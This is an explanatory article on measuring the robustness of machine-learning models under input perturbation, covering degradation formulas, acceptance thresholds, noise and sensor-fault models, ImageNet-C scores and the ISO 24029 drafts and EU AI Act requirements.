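# Robustness degradation under input perturbation as a safety metric: measuring the increase in error and setting acceptance thresholds

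## What a perturbation test is and who asks for one

A perturbation test measures how much worse a machine-learning model performs when someone degrades its inputs, for instance by adding noise to a photograph, dropping a sensor reading or putting typos in a sentence. The tester takes inputs with known correct answers, counts the model's errors, changes the inputs in a defined way and counts again. The increase in errors is a measure of robustness, which in machine learning roughly means that performance holds up when conditions get worse. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe usually state beforehand how large an increase they will accept, and the model passes if the increase stays below that limit.

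Suppose developers test a road-sign classifier on 10,000 photographs, and it mislabels 200, or 2%. They then add a fixed amount of random noise to the same photographs, about as much as a cheap camera produces at dusk, and it mislabels 260, or 2.6%. One engineer reports that error rose by 0.6 percentage points, another that it rose by 30%, and a third that the classifier kept 99.4% of its accuracy. All three are describing the same 60 extra mistakes, but the classifier would pass a limit of "at most one percentage point more error" and fail a limit of "at most 25% more errors".

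### The terms

A *perturbation* is a defined change to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a stop sign in a noisy photograph is still a stop sign, so any other label counts as an error. If the noise is so heavy that nobody could make out the sign, there is no longer a correct answer to test the model against. Replacing "good" with "awful" in a film review is not a perturbation for a sentiment model, because it changes the correct answer.

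A *perturbation family* is one kind of perturbation, such as Gaussian noise or motion blur, at all its strengths. *Severity* is how strong a perturbation is, on a stated scale. The scale may be physical, such as the standard deviation of the noise, or a set of numbered levels, like the five in ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of corrupted photographs. A claim that a model is "robust to noise" means very little without a severity, because almost any model can handle slight noise but all of them fail once the noise is strong enough.

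A system's *operating domain* is the range of conditions in which its developers intend people to use it. For a road-sign classifier, that range includes dusk but probably not the inside of a car wash.

The measurements themselves are simple arithmetic on two numbers.

| Term | Definition | Road-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | The model's error on unperturbed test inputs | 2% |
| Perturbed error | The model's error on the same inputs after perturbation | 2.6% |
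| Absolute increase | Perturbed error minus clean error | 0.6 percentage points |
| Degradation ratio | Perturbed error divided by clean error; 1 means no degradation | 1.3 |
| Relative increase in error | Degradation ratio minus 1, usually as a percentage | 30% |
| Accuracy retention | Perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 97.4 / 98, or about 0.994 |

The *acceptance threshold* is the largest degradation at which the model still passes. Developers have to set it before the test, because a team that has already seen a 30% increase in error can easily find arguments for a threshold of 35%.

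Two further terms help define what such a test covers. An *adversarial perturbation* is one that somebody searched for to make a particular model fail, rather than one drawn at random. An *unforeseen input* is one altered in a way that belongs to none of the tested families. If the road-sign team tested only noise and blur, a sign half covered by a sticker is an unforeseen input.

### Stable outputs, low error and resistance to attack

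People use the word "robust" for at least three properties, and a model can have one of them and lack the others.

A perturbation test can check whether the output stays the same. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) calls this stability in a draft standard on neural networks, and defines it as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". The tester compares the model's answers before and after the change, so the data doesn't need labels. The result can differ a good deal from the change in error. Suppose noise added to 10,000 photographs makes 110 correct labels wrong and 50 wrong labels right, and changes 30 wrong labels to different wrong ones. The output has changed on 190 photographs (1.9%), but the number of errors has grown by only 60 (0.6 percentage points). A model can also be perfectly stable but useless, such as a classifier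 that labels every photograph "speed limit".

Another is that the error stays low. A perturbation test with a threshold on error checks this, and it needs labelled data. There are two things to check, how much the error grows and how high it is, because an error that grows only slightly can still be high. A model that is wrong on 20% of clean inputs and 20.2% of noisy ones has barely degraded, but it is still far worse in noise than the road-sign classifier.

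The last is that an adversary can't find a failure. A tester using random noise samples only one or a few noise patterns per photograph. An attacker searches the possible small changes for one that causes an error, often by using the model's own gradients to push an image step by step towards a wrong label. ISO measures robustness to such attacks by the share of inputs that the model misclassifies when an attack method may alter each one up to a fixed maximum. An error of 2.6% under random noise sets no upper limit on that share, because the model can classify a photograph correctly under every noise pattern the testers drew and still misclassify it after another small change.

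Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another, as when a supplier cites a random-noise test to claim that a model "resists noise attacks."

### What a robustness claim has to name

The remedy is to say more. Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a relation with several places to fill, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, build on that account. A complete claim names four things:

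- what must stay stable (the target);
- against which changes (the modifier);
- over what range of those changes (the domain);
- within what tolerance.

A complete claim for the road-sign classifier might be that its error rate stays within 0.5 percentage points of the clean value when camera noise ranges from none to the level typical of dusk. The target is the error rate, the modifier is the noise, the domain is none to dusk level, and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points. The claim is useful because it is precise enough for a test to refute, as the result above does, whereas "the classifier is robust to noise" is too vague.

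"Domain" here means the range over which the one named factor varies, whereas the "operating domain" covers all the intended conditions of use. The tolerance is the acceptance threshold, and a wide tolerance makes a robustness requirement easy to meet. How wide it should be depends on the application. A tool that supports clinical decisions warrants a much tighter tolerance than a junk mail filter.

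The account also explains why robustness without limits is not a sensible goal. If no change to the input could affect a model's performance, then the performance doesn't depend on the input at all. Robustness is only interesting where a change could reduce performance but, within some range, doesn't. ISO's draft first defines robustness much more broadly, as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", but then calls this a general goal with several distinct properties behind it. Organisations that follow the draft must specify the intended domain of use, the atypical conditions they are considering and, where the method needs it, how the system should behave under perturbation. These requirements cover most of the four-part claim.

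### The ISO drafts and reports

The draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, covers statistical methods for assessing neural networks. DIS stands for "draft international standard", and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner in this field. The draft describes the perturbation test under the heading of "performance drops". Assessors measure performance under expected conditions with a metric that suits the task, repeat the measurement under unexpected conditions, and take the difference. ISO gives Gaussian noise, power-line interference in heart recordings, and unfamiliar accents in speech as examples of unexpected conditions.

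ISO requires assessors to determine the threshold "ahead of the assessment", based on the task, the domain, the use case and context, existing knowledge and good practice. If the measured drop is lower than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect. Developers must set thresholds when they first specify the system and justify the choice in the documentation. If they set none at that stage, they must set one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This still happens before the formal verification, but the team may already know quite well how its model performs and can choose the threshold accordingly.

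The draft also sets requirements that a single overall figure would hide. Assessors must examine each perturbation separately whenever possible, then examine meaningful combinations. They must apply a separate threshold to each part of the domain. Once the system is in use, the operator must regularly collect representative data and check them against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

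ISO gives neither a number nor a formula. The word "difference" suggests subtraction, and so the absolute increase, but the wording does not clearly exclude a percentage drop. ISO also leaves the choice of performance metric to the assessor. For the road-sign classifier, the drop could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 30, depending on the metric and formula chosen. ISO does accept a performance drop as grounds for judging a single model. It considers two other methods suitable only for comparing models with one another. One estimates the smallest input change that can alter a decision, and the other measures the curvature of the model's output space.

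None of this is in force. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the entry for *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). ISO still lists the draft at that stage and as under development, so the December 2025 text may change.

The older document in the series is ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a 2021 technical report that the European standards bodies adopted in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It surveys existing methods and sorts them into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on data and include perturbation tests. Formal methods prove that input changes within a given bound cannot alter the output, or cannot alter it by more than a set amount. Empirical methods include field trials and benchmarking. An annex covers data perturbation. The report is background material, so it gives developers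 a choice of methods but no rule for passing or failing.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The legal demand comes from the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include listed uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III) and AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices (Annex I). The official text, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers to design these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It does not define "appropriate" or mention perturbation tests, but it does tell the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph that requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use does not mention robustness.

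Paragraphs 4 and 5 split what a machine-learning researcher might call robustness. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, and it names adversarial examples. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. In the Act's terms, random noise therefore falls under robustness and adversarial perturbation under cybersecurity. ISO places adversarial robustness under robustness, so a developer who works with both texts has to check which meaning of the word applies.

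Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act applies to whole systems, while most of the research is about models. This matters in practice because paragraph 4 says a provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A road-sign classifier that degrades badly in noise might be part of a system that detects the noise and hands control to the driver. A perturbation test on the classifier alone would not account for that safeguard, or for faults elsewhere in a system whose classifier is good.

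The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, partly because the standards meant to set out how providers should comply were delayed. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect a few days before the original date. For most systems already on the market by the new dates, the rules will apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

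### Who should supply the number

Under EU product law, legislators deliberately state only the result they want and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the law, but following an ISO document does not by itself create that presumption. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the ten areas in which it has requested harmonised standards.

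Tamponi and colleagues, writing in November 2025, doubt that general standards for robustness can be adequate. They start from the intuition that small input changes should cause only small output changes in a robust model, and ask what counts as small, which outputs matter and how stable they must be. Every answer depends on the use, the data and the type of model. Their best evidence is a pair of studies that look nearly the same. Both use convolutional neural networks to detect disease in medical images, and both compare the same performance score before and after the inputs change. In one, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, the researchers tested robustness with six adversarial attack methods at three strengths each. In the other, on tuberculosis in chest X-rays, they trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones as well. A reader could infer almost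 nothing from either study's result about the kind of robustness the other tested.

Tamponi and colleagues also argue that a standard broad enough to cover both has to leave the choice of perturbations, metrics and thresholds to providers, who will then choose arbitrarily or choose what they can pass, making compliance superficial. They want general standards for principles and vocabulary, supplemented by domain-specific standards that list the relevant perturbations, and a repository of good practice that providers and standards bodies keep up to date.

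Tamponi and colleagues are responding to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). According to their summary of its 2024 report, the JRC favours a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. There is a decent case for this. Tamponi and colleagues concede that a few general documents are quicker to write and easier to maintain than dozens of special ones. General documents also give auditors a single vocabulary for products as different as medical devices and recruitment tools, and rules that avoid technical detail go out of date more slowly. But the JRC also expects these requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, and Tamponi and colleagues think requirements can hardly be both that general and that prescriptive.

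They seem to be right about thresholds. When they wrote, the scope of ISO's planned third part was still unclear. The draft that followed within weeks prescribes only when to set the threshold and what to consider. It is less clear that domain-specific standards would go further. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine the related requirement of an "appropriate level of accuracy" and find no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that defines it. They argue that an acceptance threshold is partly a judgement about which errors people should have to tolerate and that European standards bodies usually avoid such judgements, and they expect task-specific documents to avoid them too.

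Domain-specific standards could help more by specifying the perturbations than by setting the threshold. Listing perturbation families and severities for chest X-rays, for example, involves far less moral judgement than choosing a threshold. It would also close the easiest loophole, since a developer who is free to pick very mild noise can pass almost any threshold. For now, whoever runs the test must choose and defend both the perturbations and the threshold.

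### The job in order

That person has a series of decisions to make, most of them before the model processes a single perturbed test input:

1. Choose the perturbation families from the operating domain, and choose how severe to make them.
2. Choose the formula for degradation, including how to combine results across families and severities.
3. Decide whether the threshold should apply to the ratio, to the absolute increase or to both, given that a ratio can mislead when the clean error is very small or very large.
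4. Allow for sampling error. With 200 and 260 mistakes in 10,000 photographs, some of the apparent degradation may be luck, and the rule for passing has to take account of that.
5. Set the threshold and write down the justification. The strongest kind starts from a rate of failure that the application can tolerate. Where nobody can state one, developers fall back on human performance, a reference model or convention.
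6. Run the test and apply the rule as written. For language models and agents this takes extra care, because it is often harder to say which changes to a prompt leave the correct answer unchanged.
7. Judge how far a pass carries over to unforeseen inputs, and hence how much weight it can bear in an argument that the system is safe.

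## Choosing the perturbations and how strong to make them

Developers can build their list of perturbations using what ISO calls top-down and bottom-up approaches. In the top-down approach, they start from the operating domain, break it into conditions such as weather, lighting and road surface, and work out how each condition affects the input. In the bottom-up approach, they start from recorded failures, such as field reports on an earlier version of the product, and add any perturbation family that those failures reveal. ISO recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project, when there are usually few failures to study. It also asks developers to describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations. Developers then use the bottom-up approach to correct the list during development.

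The top-down list includes only what the team can imagine, and the bottom-up list includes only past failures that someone recorded.

### A hazard checklist for cameras

A checklist can help people think of perturbations. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a risk analysis method that originated in the chemical industry, to computer vision. They divided the path of light from its source, through the air to the objects in a scene, into the camera and on to the algorithm, into seven locations. They described these locations with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the air. They then combined every parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "part of" and "faster", and asked what could go wrong in each of the 884 combinations.

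The guide word "part of", applied to an object, suggests that something else covers some of it, so it might have led the road-sign team to the sticker they forgot. A guide word for periodic effects suggests a lamp that flickers at 50 Hz. Some combinations of guide word and subject mean nothing, others have several meanings, and together they produced a list of 947 hazards. Nine experts worked on the list for a year and invited others to extend it, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in *ERCIM News*.

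*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used the list to decide which image transformations matter for safety. The list had grown to 1,470 entries by then. Hu, Salay and colleagues kept 954 of them, dropping those about the algorithm, which change the software rather than the image, and those about time and the number of cameras, which altering a single image can't represent.

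They then took 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and the software library Albumentations, and kept the 45 that match an entry on the list. Defocus blur, for example, matches entry 1018, on camera focus. They dropped another 14 because those can't produce a continuous range of images. Keeping only one transformation per entry reduced the remaining 31 to eight: defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, colour jitter, and changes to brightness, contrast and the red, green and blue channels.

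Each cut has a stated reason, which an assessor needs to see. But the eight transformations cover only a small part of the 954 entries, because the candidates came from just two software collections. That coverage is enough to demonstrate a method, but a team releasing a product should list the untested hazards and either photograph those conditions or explain why they don't matter. For a camera in a moving car, the team would also have to restore the entries about time.

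### Three common noise models

Testers use noise more readily than any other family of perturbations because a line of code can produce it. In the formulas below, x is the true brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x′ is its brightness after the perturbation.

**Gaussian noise** changes each pixel value x to x′ = x + σz, where z is drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The severity is σ, and the tester clips the results to the range 0 to 1. *Deep Feature-specific Imaging* (2025) attributes this noise to the sensor's dark current (charge that builds up even without light) and signal readout, with thermal vibration in the sensor as the main origin.

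**Shot noise** changes a pixel value x to x′ = k/λ, where k is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean λx, and λ is the average number of photons that a white pixel detects during the exposure. It occurs because light arrives in separate photons at random moments. The standard deviation of a photon count is the square root of its mean, so a pixel that detects 10,000 photons on average fluctuates by 100, or 1%, while one that detects 100 fluctuates by 10, or 10%. A smaller λ therefore means a higher severity. Cooling the sensor or improving its electronics reduces thermal and readout noise but, as *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains, can't remove shot noise.

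**Impulse noise** sets a pixel x to black (x′ = 0) with probability p/2, sets it to white (x′ = 1) with probability p/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged (x′ = x). The severity is p, the share of pixels that turn black or white. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) give bit errors as a possible cause in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C.

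Getting the cause of a perturbation right matters because it determines which measurement can justify the severity. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a testing toolkit from the French research programme Confiance.ai and label its Poisson noise "thermally-induced". A team that followed this label would set the severity from the camera's temperature, but it should depend on the amount of light.

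Real sensors produce several kinds of noise at once. *Quanta Video Restoration* (2024) simulates a reading by drawing a Poisson count for the detected photons and the dark current, adding Gaussian read noise, and then rounding and clipping as the camera would. The simulated sensor detects 80% of the photons that reach it and has a dark current of 1.6 electrons per pixel per second and read noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 electrons per pixel. Another engineer can compare these figures with measurements of a real sensor, but couldn't do so with a severity label such as "noise level 3".

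### Physical units and normalised scales

A severity scale in physical units is therefore the easiest to defend, but it doesn't determine where the range should end. In *Robustness assessment and improvement of a neural network*, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues tested a small network that estimates the oxygen pressure of blood from its fluorescence after a flash of light. Working with the manufacturer, they chose six perturbation families and a plausible range for each. For example, they shifted the clock by up to 30 milliseconds and, to imitate a change of probe or lamp, weakened the signal to as little as 50% of its normal strength.

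They justify stopping at 30 milliseconds on the grounds that this is longer than the time intervals over which the network averages the signal, but those intervals have little to do with how far real clocks drift. The stopping point strongly affects the score. One of the network's two outputs scored 87%, because its error stayed within the 10% limit at 27 of the 31 offsets tested. The score would have been 100% if the test had stopped at 26 milliseconds, and 44% if it had continued to 60 and the network had failed at every offset beyond 30.

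A normalised scale expresses the severity of a perturbation relative to the data, for instance in standard deviations of a sensor's usual readings. Testers can then apply the same rule to a thermometer and a power meter, but the same severity can correspond to very different physical faults. Suppose one of two identical thermometers is in a cellar, where its readings have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the other is outdoors, where the standard deviation is 8 °C. Noise of one standard deviation is eight times as large outdoors, although a loose cable might well affect both thermometers equally.

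### Fixed levels or a range

Hendrycks and Dietterich apply 15 types of corruption at five levels each, which makes 75 fixed conditions. Fixed levels are easy to repeat, and they show roughly where a model starts to fail. Alternatively, a tester can draw a severity at random for each test input and average the errors over the whole range. If two models are equally bad at full strength but one starts to fail at a much lower severity, their averages will differ.

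An average can also hide a failure. Suppose a model's error stays at its clean value over the lower 80% of the severity range and is ten times as high above that. If severities are sampled uniformly, the average degradation ratio is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, far below the tenfold increase at high severities. A safety argument should therefore report the results for the strongest perturbations separately.

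Uniform sampling also gives strong and mild faults equal weight, although mild ones are often more common. Arcaini and colleagues let the user weight each severity by its probability. With weights that fall steadily as severity increases, the oxygen network's score for weakened signals rose from 67% to 89%. The manufacturer chose equal weights anyway, because even a very rare fault can have terrible consequences in medicine.

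Awadid and Robert add a procedure for near misses, in which testers lower the intensity until the model passes. This is a good way to find out how much noise a model can tolerate, but developers should still record that the model failed at the severity in the original requirement.

### Checking that the correct answer survives

However the developers choose the range, the strongest perturbation in it must not change the correct answer. A transformation's setting is a poor guide to whether it will, because the effect depends on the image. Hu and colleagues point out that brightening a dark photograph can make an object easier to see, while brightening an already bright one can hide it. They also reject mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of two images, because it doesn't reflect what people perceive.

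Hu and colleagues instead measure visual change as 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established score that estimates perceived image quality and equals 1 when the quality matches the original. They set the visual change to 0 if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the image. The measure puts frost, blur and noise on a common scale, and they then use experiments with people to find the limit for each.

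*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) provides some independent support for this choice. It compares 13 image metrics with labels that record whether altered images were still valid test inputs. On an industrial dataset, it reports a correlation of 0.70 for VIF and only −0.23 for mean squared error (negative because a larger error suggests a less valid image). One other metric did slightly better than VIF, at 0.78.

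With a correlation of 0.70, VIF can still misjudge many images. It also suits only changes that resemble local signal weakening plus added noise, so it can't judge a rotated image, for example. Somebody should try to give the correct answer for a sample of the most severely perturbed images without seeing the originals first.

### Eight sensor faults

SensorFault-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, is an example of making these choices together outside computer vision. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test models that use 96 hours of sensor readings to predict the hours that follow. The data come from an air-quality station in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeways around San Francisco. The benchmark's eight faults resemble problems that earlier studies found in real sensor data, and each has a severity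 s between 0 and 1.

| Fault | Change to the readings | Strength at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant offset | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Shrinks the signal | To 25% of its size |
| Noise | Adds Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Adds one outlier per affected sensor | 7.5 standard deviations |
| TimeStretch | Slows down half of the window | By a factor of 5 |
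| TimeCompress | Speeds up half of the window, then repeats its last value | By a factor of 10 |
| StuckSensor | Repeats an earlier reading | For practically the whole window |
| MissingData | Fills a gap in all channels with the last reading | For about half of the window |

The standard deviations are those of each sensor's readings in the training data. The strength θ changes linearly with severity s: θ(s) = θ(0) + s × (θ(1) − θ(0)). Except for MissingData, severity also controls how many sensors have the fault, from one up to half of them. On the wind turbine, which has 65 channels, s = 0.5 puts noise of 0.5 standard deviations on 17 channels, and s = 1 puts noise of one standard deviation on 33. If the error rises with s, a tester can't tell from the score alone whether the stronger noise or the larger number of noisy sensors caused the increase. Windmann and colleagues run a separate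 check with the share of affected sensors held fixed.

The faults change only the past readings, so the future value that the model has to predict stays as recorded. But a stuck sensor can remove the only sign of a coming change from those readings, so some of the increase in error may be unavoidable for any model.

Published fault sizes guided some of the endpoints but did not determine them. Aerospace studies report faulty sensors that shrink a signal to between 30% and 70% of its size, and the benchmark goes down to 25%. An earlier study added noise of up to three times the local standard deviation, whereas the benchmark stops at one standard deviation of the training data. The timing endpoints don't come from measured faults, and neither does the rule that at most half of the sensors fail together. Windmann and colleagues themselves cite a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature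 sensor.

They chose the endpoints to make results comparable across datasets and didn't estimate how often such faults occur in the field. They state that the scores can't certify safety or determine operating limits. A developer who wants an acceptance test can keep the design but take the endpoints, the sampling and the limit on affected sensors from the system's own fault records.

### Taking the noise level from the data

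Some developers have neither fault records nor a physical model of the noise. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, derive a noise level from the dataset alone. They compare all pairs of examples that belong to different classes, find the smallest distance between any two, and halve it:

ε = ½ × min distance(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all pairs with different labels.

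For images, the distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the smallest distance is 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes ε about 0.106, or 27 of the 255 brightness steps. The tester adds a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.

The halving ensures that the noisy versions of two examples from different classes never overlap. A perfect classifier could label all of them correctly, so Siedel and colleagues describe any loss of accuracy as theoretically avoidable. The accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way fell from 91.7% to 59.3%.

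The method ignores the sensor, so a noise level of 27 steps may be far more than the camera ever produces, or less. The network's accuracy shows no visible break at ε either. It fell steadily from 76.7% at a noise level of 0.07 to 59.3% at 0.106 and 37.5% at 0.15. The value of ε also depends on a single pair of examples, so one mislabelled near-duplicate could reduce it almost to zero, and adding data can never raise it. The method covers only noise, not blur or fog.

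Siedel and colleagues advise testing with the corruptions that occur in the application if these are known. Their method is best used when those corruptions are unknown, mainly for comparing classifiers on the same data.

### Combined perturbations

In real use, perturbations usually occur together. At dusk a camera receives less light, which makes shot noise worse, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. A model may perform well with either noise or blur but fail when both are present, so ISO asks assessors to test meaningful combinations as well.

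There are too many combinations of perturbations to test them all. Eight families at five levels each give 40 single conditions, 700 combinations of two families and 7,000 of three. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes the same combinatorial explosion in attempts to cover CV-HAZOP systematically, and SensorFault-Bench leaves combinations out. The most useful combinations to test are probably those whose perturbations share a cause, such as dusk or a failing power supply.

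The order in which perturbations are combined matters too. In a camera, motion blur forms before the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last. Adding the noise first and then blurring the image smooths much of the noise away. Combinations can also be accidental. ImageNet-C stores its images as JPEG files, so its noisy photographs are also slightly compressed.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to assume that a given severity level is equally severe for every perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, even though both run from level 1 to level 5. A model's higher error in fog may therefore reflect how thick the fog was rather than a particular weakness to fog. For the same reason, a single threshold for all perturbation families is stricter for some than for others.

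Test results can also mislead if the model saw the test perturbations in training and the report doesn't mention it. When Siedel and colleagues trained their network with random noise of up to 0.07, its accuracy at the test level of 0.106 rose from 59.3% to 88.3%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by three percentage points. A manufacturer who expects noise should train for it, but the improvement is little evidence of robustness to other perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur didn't carry over to other types. They discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it.

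SensorFault-Bench provides seven faults for training, so that developers can check whether the benefit transfers to the eight different faults in the test. Some training faults closely resemble test faults, however. For example, one adds an offset that grows over time, and a test fault adds a constant offset.

Testers also use perturbations that the real sensor can't produce. They often add Gaussian noise to finished photographs, but in a camera the noise arises in the raw sensor data, before the software adjusts colours, removes noise and compresses the file. *Beyond Image Prior* (2024) describes raw noise as well understood and noise in processed images as hard to analyse, because the processing is non-linear. Because of this mismatch, a model may fail the test on speckles that never occur in use, or pass it and then fail on the smeared blotches that a real camera leaves.

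Adding shot and read noise to the raw data and then running the camera's own processing is more realistic. But *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that synthetic images can look realistic to people and still differ statistically from real ones. The road-sign team should therefore photograph some signs at dusk and check that the classifier's error on them is close to its error under the simulated noise.

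## Formulas for degradation, worked on the same data

A degradation formula combines a model's error on clean inputs with its error on perturbed inputs, and the choice of formula can decide which of two models looks more robust. Suppose classifiers A and B label the same 10,000 photographs, first clean and then with the same noise added. A's mistakes rise from 200 to 500 and B's from 1,000 to 1,400. In the table, E is the clean error and E′ is the perturbed error.

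| Measure | Formula | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed error | E′ | 5% | 14% | A |
| Absolute increase | E′ − E | 3 points | 4 points | A |
| Degradation ratio | E′ / E | 2.5 | 1.4 | B |
| Relative increase in error | E′ / E − 1 | 150% | 40% | B |
| Accuracy retention | (1 − E′) / (1 − E) | 96.9% | 95.6% | A |

The absolute increase counts every extra mistake equally, wherever the model started. The degradation ratio measures the extra mistakes against the model's own clean mistakes. A's 300 extra mistakes are a lot next to its original 200, while B's 400 look modest next to 1,000. Accuracy retention measures them against the model's correct answers, 9,800 for A and 9,000 for B. Written out, the last two measures differ only in the denominator:

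relative increase = (E′ − E) / E

1 − accuracy retention = (E′ − E) / (1 − E)

The clean accuracies of A and B are close (98% and 90%), so dividing by them hardly affects the comparison, but B's clean error is five times A's. Most pairs of fairly accurate models follow this pattern, so accuracy retention usually agrees with the absolute increase in error, while the error ratio often doesn't. A rule that the error must not double would reject A and accept B, although A makes only slightly more than a third as many mistakes as B under noise. Developers may have other reasons for using the error ratio, but it doesn't show which model makes fewer mistakes.

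The names of these measures are not standardized. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) divides performance on corrupted images by performance on clean ones and calls the result "relative performance under corruption" (rPC). This is accuracy retention with a detection score in place of accuracy, and higher is better. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models that estimate one physical quantity from sensors for others, uses the same abbreviation for corrupted error divided by clean error, where higher is worse. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests models on scientific questions about images, reports one minus accuracy retention as "predictive degradation", so A would score 3.1% and B 4.4%. Any report of these measures should therefore print the formula next to the number.

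Accuracy retention can't be calculated for models that predict a quantity rather than a label, because they have no accuracy. The error ratio can, but its value depends on the kind of error used. Windmann and colleagues divide mean squared errors in SensorFault-Bench, while *Reliable Virtual Sensing* divides root mean squared errors. If every prediction misses by twice as much as before, the first ratio is 4 and the second is 2, so a model held to a threshold of 3 would fail on the first and pass on the second.

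### Scaling by a reference model

The scores that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined for ImageNet-C allow for the unequal difficulty of the perturbation families by dividing a model's error by that of a reference model on the same corrupted images. Their reference is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For one perturbation family, with sums over the five severity levels s:

corruption error (CE) = Σₛ E′ₛ(model) / Σₛ E′ₛ(AlexNet)

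relative corruption error = Σₛ [E′ₛ(model) − E(model)] / Σₛ [E′ₛ(AlexNet) − E(AlexNet)]

They multiply both by 100, so AlexNet always scores 100. Lower scores are better. Averaging over the 15 families gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE.

Within one family, all models share the same denominator, so CE puts them in the same order as perturbed error does, and relative CE in the same order as the absolute increase. The reference model, AlexNet, affects the order only when a tester averages over families, because families on which it does badly get less weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which would turn mCE into a plain average of errors. The arithmetic works with any baseline, but a different one can reverse the order of two models whose strengths lie in different families.

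The published results for Gaussian noise show how much the formulas can differ on real models. ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015, and its error under noise is calculated here from its published CE of 80.

| Gaussian noise, mean of five levels | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Perturbed error | 88.6% | about 71% |
| Absolute increase | 45 points | 47 points |
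| Degradation ratio | 2.04 | 2.97 |
| Accuracy retention | 20% | 38% |
| Corruption error | 100 | 80 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 104 |

ResNet-50 is clearly better than AlexNet on noisy photographs, but its accuracy falls by slightly more points and its ratio of noisy error to clean error is much higher. This is partly because AlexNet had less room to get worse. Its clean error was already 0.435, so even if noise had made every answer wrong, its ratio would have been only 1 / 0.435, or 2.3.

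Across all 15 families, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from such figures that robustness "in itself has barely changed" since AlexNet, and that the better results on corrupted images come mostly from better accuracy in general. This conclusion follows if degradation is measured in points lost, but not if it is measured by accuracy retention, because the same published figures imply that ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet about 37%. Some comparisons don't depend on the formula in this way. DenseNet-121, a later design, has a clean error of 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but does better on both scores, with an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8.

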